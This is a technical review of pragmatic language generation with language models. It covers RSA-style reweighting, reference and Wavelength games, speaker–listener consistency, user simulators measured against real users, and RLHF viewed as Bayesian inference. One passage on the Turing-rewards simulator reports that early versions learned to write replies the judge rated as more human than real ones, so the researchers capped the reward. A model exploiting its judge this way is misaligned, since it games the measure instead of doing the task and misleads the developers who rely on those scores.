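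In the other two tasks, guessing helps the judge more than the speaker. Picking one of the three labels at random is right a third of the time, so Mistral-7B's 33% and 38% show little or no ability to judge. In the deduction task, guessing would score 50%, and 13 of the 14 models scored 56% or less. Formatting also lowered some of the scores. The scoring program could read only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements on deduction, which explains the model's score of 5%.

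The researchers also checked whether a correct judgement predicts a correct production on the same item. The answer varied widely:

| Model and task | Correct production if the model judged the item correctly | Correct production if it misjudged the item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, false presuppositions (scenarios) | 97% | 3% |
| LLaMA-8B, false presuppositions (claims) | 9% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, antipresuppositions | 64% | 100% |
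| Phi-4, deduction | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, deduction | 24% | 79% |

The results for Phi-4 and Mistral-7B may be opposite because one model always answered "true" and the other always answered "false". Both judged about half the deductions correctly, as would any model that gave the same verdict every time. If one kind of item is also easier for speakers, these constant verdicts would produce strong links in opposite directions.

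### When a better judge improves the ranking

A judge is more useful for ranking when it is right on the items the speaker gets wrong. With antipresuppositions, GPT-4o chose the right word for every item it misjudged, so all its mistakes as a speaker were on items it judged correctly. Using its judgements to choose the word might therefore have raised its success from 67% to about 92%. With the false scenarios, most of its failures as a speaker were on items it also misjudged, so its judgements could have corrected few of them. A weak link between judging and producing, which Sieker and Zarrieß present as a problem for evaluation, can thus help a pragmatic speaker.

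However, judging whether a sentence is appropriate differs from predicting how a person will interpret it. "A sun is shining" is odd, but nobody would misunderstand it. In the earlier owl example, the sentence about its hat is a good description but leaves people guessing between the two pictures. The judge of false presuppositions also had an easier task than a real listener, because the prompt stated the false assumption.

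### Clues on a scale

*On the Same Wavelength?* tests predictions of interpretation more directly. In the party game Wavelength, the speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and a target number. The speaker gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 on this scale, people given the clue "early winter" guessed 76 on average.

The study recruited 708 people and used 50 scales with two targets each, for a total of 100 problems. For each problem, the researchers collected five clues from participants and wrote one themselves. Fifteen people guessed a number from each clue. The researchers kept the clue with the smallest average error and collected another 25 guesses for it.

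As listeners, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people. The guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, but the models' guesses were more concentrated than people's. Such a listener model underestimates how much listeners disagree, so it may rate a clue as safe even though some people would guess far from the target.

For the speaker's role, the researchers either asked the model directly for a clue or asked it to reason step by step first. They then applied a version of RSA to each method. With 32 clues from the model as candidates, the speaker says clue $u_k$ with probability

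$$\frac{b(u_k)\,m(u_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{32}b(u_j)\,m(u_j)}$$

As before, $b$ is the base speaker's probability for a clue and $m$ is the listener model's probability for the target. Both come from the same language model. Suppose the base speaker is three times as likely to propose "jeans" as "novella", but the listener model is six times as likely to guess the target from "novella". If these were the only clues, the speaker would say "novella" two thirds of the time.

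The next table shows the average distance between the target and the listeners' mean guess when Qwen3 32B was the speaker. The listeners were Qwen3 32B itself, another language model and people.

| Listener | Direct | Direct, reweighted | Step by step | Step by step, reweighted | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
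| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Reweighting helped with all three listeners, and with human listeners it helped more than step-by-step reasoning did. It reduced people's error by 3.6 points for direct prompting and 2.6 points for step-by-step prompting, about half the difference in error between the model's clues and human clues. This is good evidence that a language model can be a useful listener model without further training.

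The gain shrinks as the listener becomes less like the listener model. For direct prompting, it was 6.7 points with Qwen, 5.3 with Llama and 3.6 with people. Qwen also guessed better from the reweighted clues than from human ones, while people did the opposite. Part of the difference may be noise, since the researchers collected only five human guesses for each machine-written clue. Averaging so few guesses increases the errors for every method and can make a real improvement look smaller.

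The human clues also had an advantage because the researchers had already chosen the best of six by testing them on people. They beat the machine clues, which came from 32 candidates reweighted by a model, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the candidates and how much from the ranking. Using 32 candidates worked better than using ten, but Qwen was the listener in that comparison.

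### Explicit pragmatic models built from language models

The Wavelength speaker leaves the whole interpretation to a language model. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, July 2026) proposes dividing the work into smaller steps. In its SAGE framework, a language model generates alternatives and evaluates them, for example by judging whether a description is true of an object. Ordinary program code then combines the results according to a pragmatic theory.

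They tested this first in reference games with text descriptions of coloured shapes, using GPT-3.5. The model proposed descriptions of the target without considering the distractors. It then identified which objects each description fitted, and the program computed the share of distractors that the description ruled out. If no description ruled out all of them, the model added details to the best ones and the cycle repeated, up to five times. As a baseline, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly for a description that would solve the task, and gave it a worked example.

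With four or eight distractors, the repeated cycle produced more discriminating descriptions than the baseline, as judged by one of the researchers. With one distractor, there was no clear difference. A version without the cycle, which generated ten descriptions and picked the most discriminating, did worse than the baseline. This version is close to the sample-and-rank procedure, so ranking does not always help. Its base speaker had no information about the distractors, and its evaluator made mistakes. Even the full version often kept searching after it had found a description that a person would have accepted.

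The second test concerned unusual wording. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests an indirect or untypical killing, because a speaker would otherwise say "killed". When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly what such sentences meant, it almost always chose the typical event. The version with explicit steps asked the model for other ways to describe each event and ruled out an interpretation if a simpler description was available. With these steps, the model chose the untypical event about 80% of the time, but it interpreted only about 80% of ordinary sentences correctly, whereas it was almost always right about them when asked directly.

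A third test compared the models with people on a wider range of implied meanings. It used 120 new items with answers from 285 people, and 20 items from earlier work. A program checked whether a speaker had broken one of Grice's maxims, then asked a language model to propose interpretations. Averaged over three language models, this method was more accurate than asking for the answer directly and fitted people's choices better. The improvement came from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, not from the stronger GPT-4o. Much of the gain remained when the researchers removed the maxims and had the model only propose interpretations.

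Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that language models are better at proposing alternatives than at evaluating their formal properties. People rated the proposed interpretations about as natural as those the researchers had written. But when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator, it reported violations of nearly every maxim, far more than people did. Models did better as judges in the antipresupposition task, where the question was the intuitive one of whether a sentence sounds right. Whether one statement logically follows from another is a formal question, and most models in the deduction task judged this no better than chance. A prompt for a listener model should therefore ask which object or meaning a reader would choose, not whether the sentence satisfies a theoretical criterion.

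### Moore's paradox and mismatched roles

RSA's pragmatic listener interprets an utterance by considering when a speaker would say it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models do this, using a sentence studied by the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting something normally implies believing it.

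The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Overall, the models, like people, found such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions. When the context described a character reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without.

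To find out what these judgements depended on, the researchers described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, Robin's beliefs and what Robin was doing. In the speaker role, each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In the listener role, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said.

The basic RSA speaker is a poor standard here, since it may say anything true and so may utter Moore's sentence whenever it is raining and Robin has no idea. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement of truth with a rule about what the speaker may say:

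$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\propto\frac{A(s,u)}{n(u)}$$

$A(s,u)$ is 1 if the rule permits the sentence $u$ in the situation $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $n(u)$ is the number of situations in which $u$ is literally true. One rule lets people assert only what their evidence supports, and another lets them assert only what they believe. The rule about belief best matched the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models.

As listeners, however, the models did not apply the rule they followed as speakers. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but feels certain that it isn't. As speakers, most of the models had Robin say that it was not safe and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that", yet as listeners they accepted that Robin could say this sentence.

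Zheng and colleagues measured two kinds of mismatch for Moore's sentence. A false positive is a situation that the model considers possible as a listener although, as a speaker, it would not use the sentence there. A false negative is a situation in which the model would use the sentence as a speaker but rejects it as a listener. The ranges cover the averages for the four model families:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
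|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2–34% | 27–58% |
| False negatives | 0–25% | changed by at most 11 percentage points |

The listener and speaker roles matched in every situation in only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Reasoning increased false positives in every family. When the sentence had no context, the models rejected it in 70% of their written reasoning by citing a rule, such as the paradox itself. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labeled the reasoning. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

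A language model with this inconsistency may still be a good listener model. A pragmatic speaker needs accurate predictions of what people will understand, and people are also inconsistent between speaking and listening. In the experiments with boots and mitts, speakers chose their words very consistently, but most listeners made little use of that consistency. A model whose listener perfectly matched its speaker would have mispredicted those listeners. Zheng and colleagues compared the models' two roles with each other, not with people's ratings of the same situations, so their error rates measure inconsistency rather than wrong predictions about people.

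### What theory-of-mind tests leave out

Much of the debate about whether language models understand other minds concerns a different kind of test, which checks whether a model can track a character's false belief. In a typical test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves the ball to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket. Kosinski tested language models on such tasks in work published in 2024. Ullman had found in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make a model fail. Shapira and colleagues compared the models with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

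Even a model that reliably answers these questions about beliefs may fail to use its answers in another task. SimpleToM, a set of short stories from 2024, tests this. In one story, Mary picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the checkout. Models usually answered correctly that she did not know about the mould. They did much worse when asked whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and worse still when asked whether paying was reasonable. Reminding a model of its answer about what Mary knew improved its later answers.

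A listener model has to do the harder part of this task, predicting what a person will do. The effect of the reminder is encouraging for pragmatic speakers, because a separate call to a listener model also prompts the model to consider what the reader knows. A model that writes a warning in one step may not use its knowledge that the reader is unaware of the danger, but a program can bring that knowledge into the choice by asking how an uninformed reader would react to each draft. SimpleToM tested models from 2024, however, so its scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

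### Three instructors and one builder

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests whether models use what they know about others when they write. Three instructors, all copies of the same model, each see a different wall of a target structure made of coloured blocks, so none of them can describe the whole structure. They tell a builder what to do, one block at a time. The builder sees the current structure and the messages, but not the target. A message is wasted if it repeats what another instructor has just said.

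The study extends Nguyen's bounded pragmatic speaker to several speakers. If $z$ is what the group needs to convey, and instructor $i$ wants to convey $z_i$, the best joint choice of messages satisfies

$$P(u_1,u_2,u_3 \mid z)\propto\left(\prod_{i=1}^{3}P_{S_i}(u_i \mid z_i)\right)\cdot P_L(z \mid u_1,u_2,u_3)$$

The listener term depends on all three messages together. Three individually clear messages can still fail as a group, for example if each is a request for a different block.

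Before each message, the instructor writes private reasoning that the others do not see. This lets the researchers separate three kinds of failure:

- Reasoning: the instructor's private notes identify the wrong missing block, layer or size.
- Modelling others: the message adds nothing new, ignores what only this instructor can see, or overlooks a conflict with another instructor.
- Wording: the notes are correct, but the messages do not give the builder enough detail to find a correct move.

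Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as instructors on 20 structures, with 20 turns per game. The builder was always GPT-4o-mini. The game itself measured progress towards the target, while GPT-4o-mini scored the private reasoning and the messages by answering a list of questions about each. The averages for the two groups of models were:

| | Measured by | Seven proprietary models | Eight open-weight models |
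|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 66% |
| Modelling others | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 50% |
| Progress towards the target | Game | 39% | 53% |

The group with better reasoning and messages made less progress. Scores also varied widely within each group. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 67.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 28.5%. The much smaller Mistral-7B scored 63.1%.

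The weaker teams seem to have made less progress mainly because their instructors asked the builder to remove too many blocks. Across the 15 models, excess removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress. Models that made more use of what only they could see also tended to have the builder remove more blocks, and Nath and colleagues argue that this is why these models' better messages led to worse results. That causal explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 models.

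The scores for reasoning and for modelling others were nearly the same whether or not the builder then made a correct move. Only a separate score, for whether the messages were sufficient as a group, was clearly higher when the builder moved correctly. But GPT-4o-mini both gave that score and acted as the builder, so the score may match the builder's success because the same model interpreted the messages in both roles. The researchers did not have people check any of the scores.

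The builder also received up to five moves that the game had verified as correct. With this help, a vague message might do little harm, while a precise but mistaken request to remove a block could lose a turn. The low score of a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore shows that its messages worked badly with this builder under these rules, not that people would have found them harder to follow than Mistral-7B's.

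### Whether human theories suit language models

All these tests borrow their categories from theories of human conversation. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that borrowing them from Gricean theories is a mistake. These theories explain implied meanings by assuming that both participants are rational, cooperate and care about the truth, whereas a language model produces probable words. A test of whether a model follows Grice's maxims may therefore measure it against assumptions that do not apply to it.

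In support, Gvoždiak cites McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models do better when a task is common in their training data and when the correct answer is a probable string of words. This holds even for tasks that have a single correct answer and do not depend on probability. Gvoždiak considers RSA a better fit because it describes communication as choosing the best option under uncertainty and does not depend on a sharp line between literal and implied meaning.

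An engineer building a pragmatic speaker can accept much of this and still use the human theories. The listener whose reaction matters is a person, so theories of how people interpret language are relevant. The model that predicts the reaction does not need to have intentions or follow maxims itself. Its predictions of people's guesses in Wavelength are just as useful for choosing a clue if it makes them from patterns in text alone.

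McCoy and colleagues' findings are still a concern for engineers, because a listener model that is less reliable when the correct answer is improbable may fail on unusual interpretations, such as those of a literal-minded reader or a newcomer. Good average results on ordinary sentences would not reveal this weakness.

Gvoždiak also objects that researchers study language models in the roles of human speakers and listeners but neglect how people behave when they talk to machines. That behaviour is changing. Yakura and colleagues, whom Gvoždiak cites, found that expressions typical of ChatGPT have become more common in speech on YouTube. A listener model trained on older conversations between people may therefore mispredict how today's users react to a machine, and only new data from those users can correct it.

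## Comparisons of simulated users with real ones

In open conversation, people react to a message in many ways. They may write a reply, change their mind, give a rating or do what the message recommends. A user simulator is a language model that produces such reactions in place of a person. It can serve as a listener model if a program turns the reactions into scores. Suppose the conversation so far is $x$ and the speaker is considering the message $u$. The program samples $K$ reactions from the simulator and averages their value:

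$$m(u)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(y_k),\qquad y_k\sim P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,u)$$

The function $g$ might be 1 if the simulated user solved their problem and 0 if not, or it might be the rating they gave. The speaker outputs the message with the highest $m$.

The simplest simulator is an ordinary chat model prompted to play a user, often with a description of the person. The alternative is to train a model on what real people wrote. Chat models have learned to be helpful assistants, and they tend to keep acting like assistants when they play the user.

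### Three tests of a simulator

Researchers test simulators in three ways:

- Human-likeness: can a judge tell the simulated reply from a person's?
- Matching: does the simulated reply agree with what a particular person wrote in the same situation?
- Ranking: does the simulator put candidate messages in the order in which they work with people?

A speaker needs a simulator that passes the ranking test, and the other two can be misleading substitutes. Suppose an assistant can explain how to fix a router in three short steps or in twelve detailed ones. Of the people who get the short version, 80% reply "works now, thanks" and the rest "still broken". With the long version only 50% succeed, because the others lose their place. Three invented simulators write the same two replies, and half of all users get each version:

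| | "Works now" after short version | "Works now" after long version | "Works now" overall | Agreement with a given person's reply | Version ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 50% | 65% | – | Short |
| Reversed simulator | 50% | 80% | 65% | 50% | Long |
| Always-satisfied simulator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% | Neither |
| Accurate simulator | 80% | 50% | 65% | 59% | Short |

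The reversed simulator passes the human-likeness test but ranks the wrong version first. It writes the same replies as people in the same proportions, so a judge who does not know which version works better can only guess whether the replies came from people or the simulator. A judge who knew how often each version works could identify the simulator, but could also rank the versions without it. The always-satisfied simulator matches people's reactions most often but cannot rank the versions. The accurate simulator matches them less often because people's reactions vary.

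### Learning from people's replies

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, train a simulator to match what people meant. Copying their exact words is a poor goal, they argue, because the same person might express disagreement as "bad idea" or as "not a good start". A model that copies wording may pick up someone's emojis and miss their opinion. The method therefore treats a reply as a set of inner states, such as pity for the victims of a fire or disagreement with a policy. If $M(y)$ is the set that the real reply expresses and $M(\hat y)$ the set in the simulated one, the aim is to minimise the number of states found in only one of them:

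$$|M(y)\setminus M(\hat y)|+|M(\hat y)\setminus M(y)|$$

If the real reply expresses pity, disagreement and sarcasm, and the simulated one expresses pity and approval, the count is three. Training works as follows:

1. The program picks one of six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or communication (for example, whether the person answers directly or asks a question).
2. The model predicts the person's state on that dimension several times, using the context and a profile of the person.
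3. Another language model compares the predictions with the real reply and scores each from 0 to 1.
4. The model also writes complete replies after reasoning about the person's states, and the judge scores how well these match the real reply.
5. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO makes outputs more likely if they scored above the average for their group.

Scoring the states separately shows which one the model got wrong, unlike a single score for the whole reply. On six collections of real comments, reviews, emails and chats, the model scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with people's replies, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative and 9.5 before training. In a live test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and then compared their answers with those of three simulators. The new model's answer was rated mostly similar or nearly identical by 55.9% of participants, compared with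 45.0% for the best alternative. Participants were evidently much more lenient than the judge.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, aim for human-likeness instead. They first train a model to imitate real replies, along with reasoning that could have led to them. The model then writes four replies in each context. A judge sees each one beside the real reply, along with the person's earlier messages, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply looks like the person's) to 7 (the simulated one does). The reward is

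$$\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A reply that the judge cannot distinguish from the real one scores 4 and earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The researchers added this cap because early versions learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

When 360 people tried to identify the real reply, they chose the new model's reply 57% of the time in chats, compared with 50% for a model trained to match the content of real replies. On Reddit, both models were close to 50%. A result above 50% is a mixed success, since it suggests that the simulated replies still differ from real ones in a way that people take for human. By the judge's scores, the new model matched the content of real replies about as well as the model trained to do so.

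A numerical reward does not explain whether a simulated user was too polite or too predictable. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, therefore add written criticism:

1. The model writes several drafts.
2. A judge scores each draft and writes a critique of it.
3. The same model writes a new version with the critique in its prompt, and the judge scores that too.
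4. GRPO compares all the drafts and new versions with one another, and trains the model to produce the better ones without seeing a critique.
5. A second update trains the model to make better use of critiques.

In step 4, an output with score $r$ gets the weight $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's scores. Training therefore moves the model towards a new version that improves on the drafts.

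The resulting model, DITTO, averaged 0.726 on ten benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for training on scores alone and 0.533 before training. The critiques raised the score on the two user-simulation benchmarks from 0.863 to 0.930 and from 0.683 to 0.713. But the score fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56, on a test of imitating pupils' mistakes in maths, which matters because a listener model has to predict people's mistakes.

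### Whether realism improves the ranking

*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how well a human-likeness test of simulated users predicts whether they rank search systems well. The simulators imitated people clicking on search results. In the human-likeness test, a classifier tried to tell their sessions from real ones. A second test compared each simulator's ranking of ten search systems with a ranking based on relevance labels. Across 48 runs with four simulators, the correlation between the two results was only 0.09.

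On one collection of searches, the classifier detected two of the simulators about equally easily, with an AUC of 0.91 for the first and 0.92 for the second (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). But Kendall's $\tau$ between the simulator's ranking of the search systems and the reference ranking was 0.82 for the first and 0.07 for the second, which clicked on results according to their position and ignored their relevance. On another collection, the simulator that was easiest to detect produced the best ranking ($\tau$ = 0.96), while the hardest to detect reached 0.78. The search systems were artificial and the reference ranking came from labels, so the study does not show how real users would have ranked the systems.

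Realism can matter more when simulated users serve to estimate how well a system works. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) simulates people who search by conversation. Its prompted simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. No prompt brought the AUC of a classifier separating simulated from real users below about 0.85, but fine-tuning on real messages lowered it to 0.45. Three people who read whole dialogues each picked out the real user in 28 to 30 of 30 trials against the prompted simulator, and in 4 to 11 of 30 against the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give about 15, so they apparently noticed a difference but mistook the fine-tuned simulator for the real user.

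Fine-tuning the simulator changed the estimated quality of search results but not the ranking of search systems, which came from a separate component that judges relevance. In one collection, real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the prompted simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator's. A developer who relied on the prompted simulator might release a system that fails most users. The simulator still overestimated quality when prompted to write terse messages.

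### The same agent with simulated and real customers

Two studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Some of the differences in behaviour were large:

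| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once, so the agent seldom had to ask for them. Four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour still differed from people. On an index of similarity to people, where people score 92.7, a version of HumanLM scored 46.9 and the best prompted model 76.0. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human but lowered its score on the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

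The benchmark's measure of success also matches people's judgments poorly. Of the conversations it counted as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it counted as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested another agent, GPT-4o, with people in four countries. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six success rates possible in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%. This selection set the simulated average at 50%, close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with people in the United States. But the agreement was much worse at particular levels. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users had always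 failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

Part of this mismatch is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails in all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were hard but possible. But chance does not explain why the mismatch was larger for some groups. The average gap, weighted by the number of attempts at each level, was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

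The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who had caused the failure:

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Someone who used simulated conversations to improve the agent would therefore focus on the agent's errors and overlook real customers' confusion.

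Neither study tested several agents with real people, so neither shows whether simulated customers would rank agents correctly. If simulators raised every agent's success rate by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But if simulated customers volunteer every detail, an agent that is good at clarifying vague requests benefits little from that skill and could be ranked too low.

### Rankings of systems and choices by individuals

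Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared ratings of nine AI assistants. People held 909 conversations with them about maths problems or documents they wanted to write. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the simulated conversations. The researchers computed Spearman correlations with people's ratings for single conversations, for 27 groups (each assistant at three levels of difficulty or with three kinds of document) and for the nine assistants:

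| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, basic prompt | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths, with user profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, basic prompt | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, with user profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The basic prompt asked the model to reason before each message. For documents, people rated most assistants about equally, so there was little ranking to recover. The profiles improved the correlation for the groups, but they were drawn from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. A speaker that has to predict a new user's reaction has no such information. Messages that looked more human did not always give a higher correlation. In maths, the profile that brought a judge closest to chance at recognising simulated messages gave a correlation of 0.63 for the groups, while a profile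 whose messages were easier to recognise gave 0.77.

Training may also improve simulators' ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings of the same conversations correlated better with people's than prompted simulators' ratings did. Agreement was weaker in *KnowSim* (2026), which tests whether assistants give users the right amount of information. Its correlations between simulated and human results ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, depending on the measure.

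Two simulators can agree with each other more closely than either agrees with people. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to users' emotions, simulators from two different model families produced rankings with a correlation of 0.93, but their correlations with a human ranking were 0.82 and 0.70. The two models that people ranked highest were in the middle of the simulators' rankings. *Wrong Together* (2026) argues more generally that agreement among simulators must be distinguished from validity, and that any correction of their estimates needs to be checked against human evidence.

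In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of ranking within a candidate set. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models side by side and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile that included their values and what they wanted from AI. In one version it ranked the person's own four conversations, and in the other it held four conversations itself and ranked those. To see how consistent people were, the researchers also compared each person's ranking with the ratings that person had just given.

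| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall preferences | Average $\tau$ with the person's ranking | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0 | 25% |
| Simulator, from the person's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulator, from its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The simulator reproduced the overall popularity of the models almost perfectly, but a $\tau$ of 0.22 means that it ordered only 61% of an individual's pairs correctly. Both can be true because averaging over 1,855 rankings cancels most of the errors. The first column also covers only four models, and the simulator that read people's conversations still put the top two in the wrong order. The averages may be enough for choosing one model for a whole population, but a speaker choosing a reply for one person in one conversation depends on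 the weaker results for individuals.

The order in which models were shown caused some of the simulator's errors. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model shown as best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models, so this bias largely averaged out, but it still affected single rankings. A speaker could reduce the bias by scoring each candidate separately or by averaging over several orders.

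*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) found a similar limit in role-playing conversations. A judge with rules tailored to each user ranked 61% of reply pairs in the same order as that user's ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge could see the user's real reaction, and agreement fell to 55% without it. The study covered only five users.

### How to check the ranking

A check of a simulator's ranking should use the kind of messages that it will have to rank. They should come from the base speaker, and some should be messages that the simulator ranked first in a large set, because selection favours the ones it overrates. The check would then run as follows:

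1. Collect several candidate messages for each of many contexts.
2. Show every candidate to several people, with each person seeing only one candidate per context, and record what they do or how they rate it. None of these people's data may have played a part in training the simulator or choosing its prompt.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the simulator's scores and people's average reactions within each candidate set, and average it over the sets.
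4. Split the people into two halves and compute the same correlation between the halves, to see how much agreement is possible.
5. Have new people react to the simulator's top choice and to a random candidate from the same set, and compare the outcomes.

The correlation has to be computed within each set because pooling the sets can hide a complete failure to rank the answers within them. Suppose people rate two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 4 and 3. A simulator that predicts 8, 9, 3 and 4 ranks the worse answer higher both times. Its correlation with people over all four answers is still 0.92, because it predicts higher ratings for the easy question. The 27 groups in SimulatorArena also mix levels of difficulty, so part of their correlation may be unrelated to choosing between assistants.

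Several people are needed because individual reactions vary so much. If one message works for 70% of people and another for 60%, a test with one person per message favours the better message 28% of the time, favours the worse one 18% of the time, and otherwise ends in a tie. With 100 people per message, the better one comes out ahead more than 90% of the time. In SimulatorArena, when two people wrote a document on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9% of pairs. PRISM-X computed its correlations within each set of conversations, but only one person ranked each set.

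Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. Researchers would then report whether the agents ranked the same with people as with simulators.

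## Training language models on predicted listener reactions

Developers can use a listener model's scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring utterances, instead of using them to rank candidates. White and colleagues trained their amortised speaker this way in reference games, and many chatbots learn similarly from predicted human ratings. Flaws in the scores can do more harm in training than in ranking, because training can make the model often produce sentences that it almost never produced before.

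### Reward models as listener models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's outputs, and a reward model $R$ learns to predict their judgements. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model $S$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim S}[R(u)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,S_0)$$

The first term is the average predicted rating of the model's outputs. The second is a penalty for departing from $S_0$, the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(S(u)/S_0(u))$, so the whole expression equals

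$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim S}\left[\log\frac{S(u)}{S_0(u)\,e^{R(u)/\beta}}\right]$$

Rescaling the product in the denominator so that it adds up to one gives a probability distribution:

$$S^*(u)=\frac{1}{Z}\,S_0(u)\,e^{R(u)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,S^*)$ plus a constant, so it is highest when $S$ equals $S^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and training as a search for the network closest to the posterior. Nguyen adds that $S^*$ has the form of a bounded pragmatic speaker, where $S_0$ is the base speaker and $e^{R(u)/\beta}$ is the listener model. If the reward is the logarithm of a listener's probability of recovering the meaning, then $1/\beta$ corresponds to the rationality parameter $\alpha$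 in RSA.

Suppose a model can give three replies, A, B and C, with predicted ratings of 0, 1 and 2. The best possible result of training depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\beta=1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

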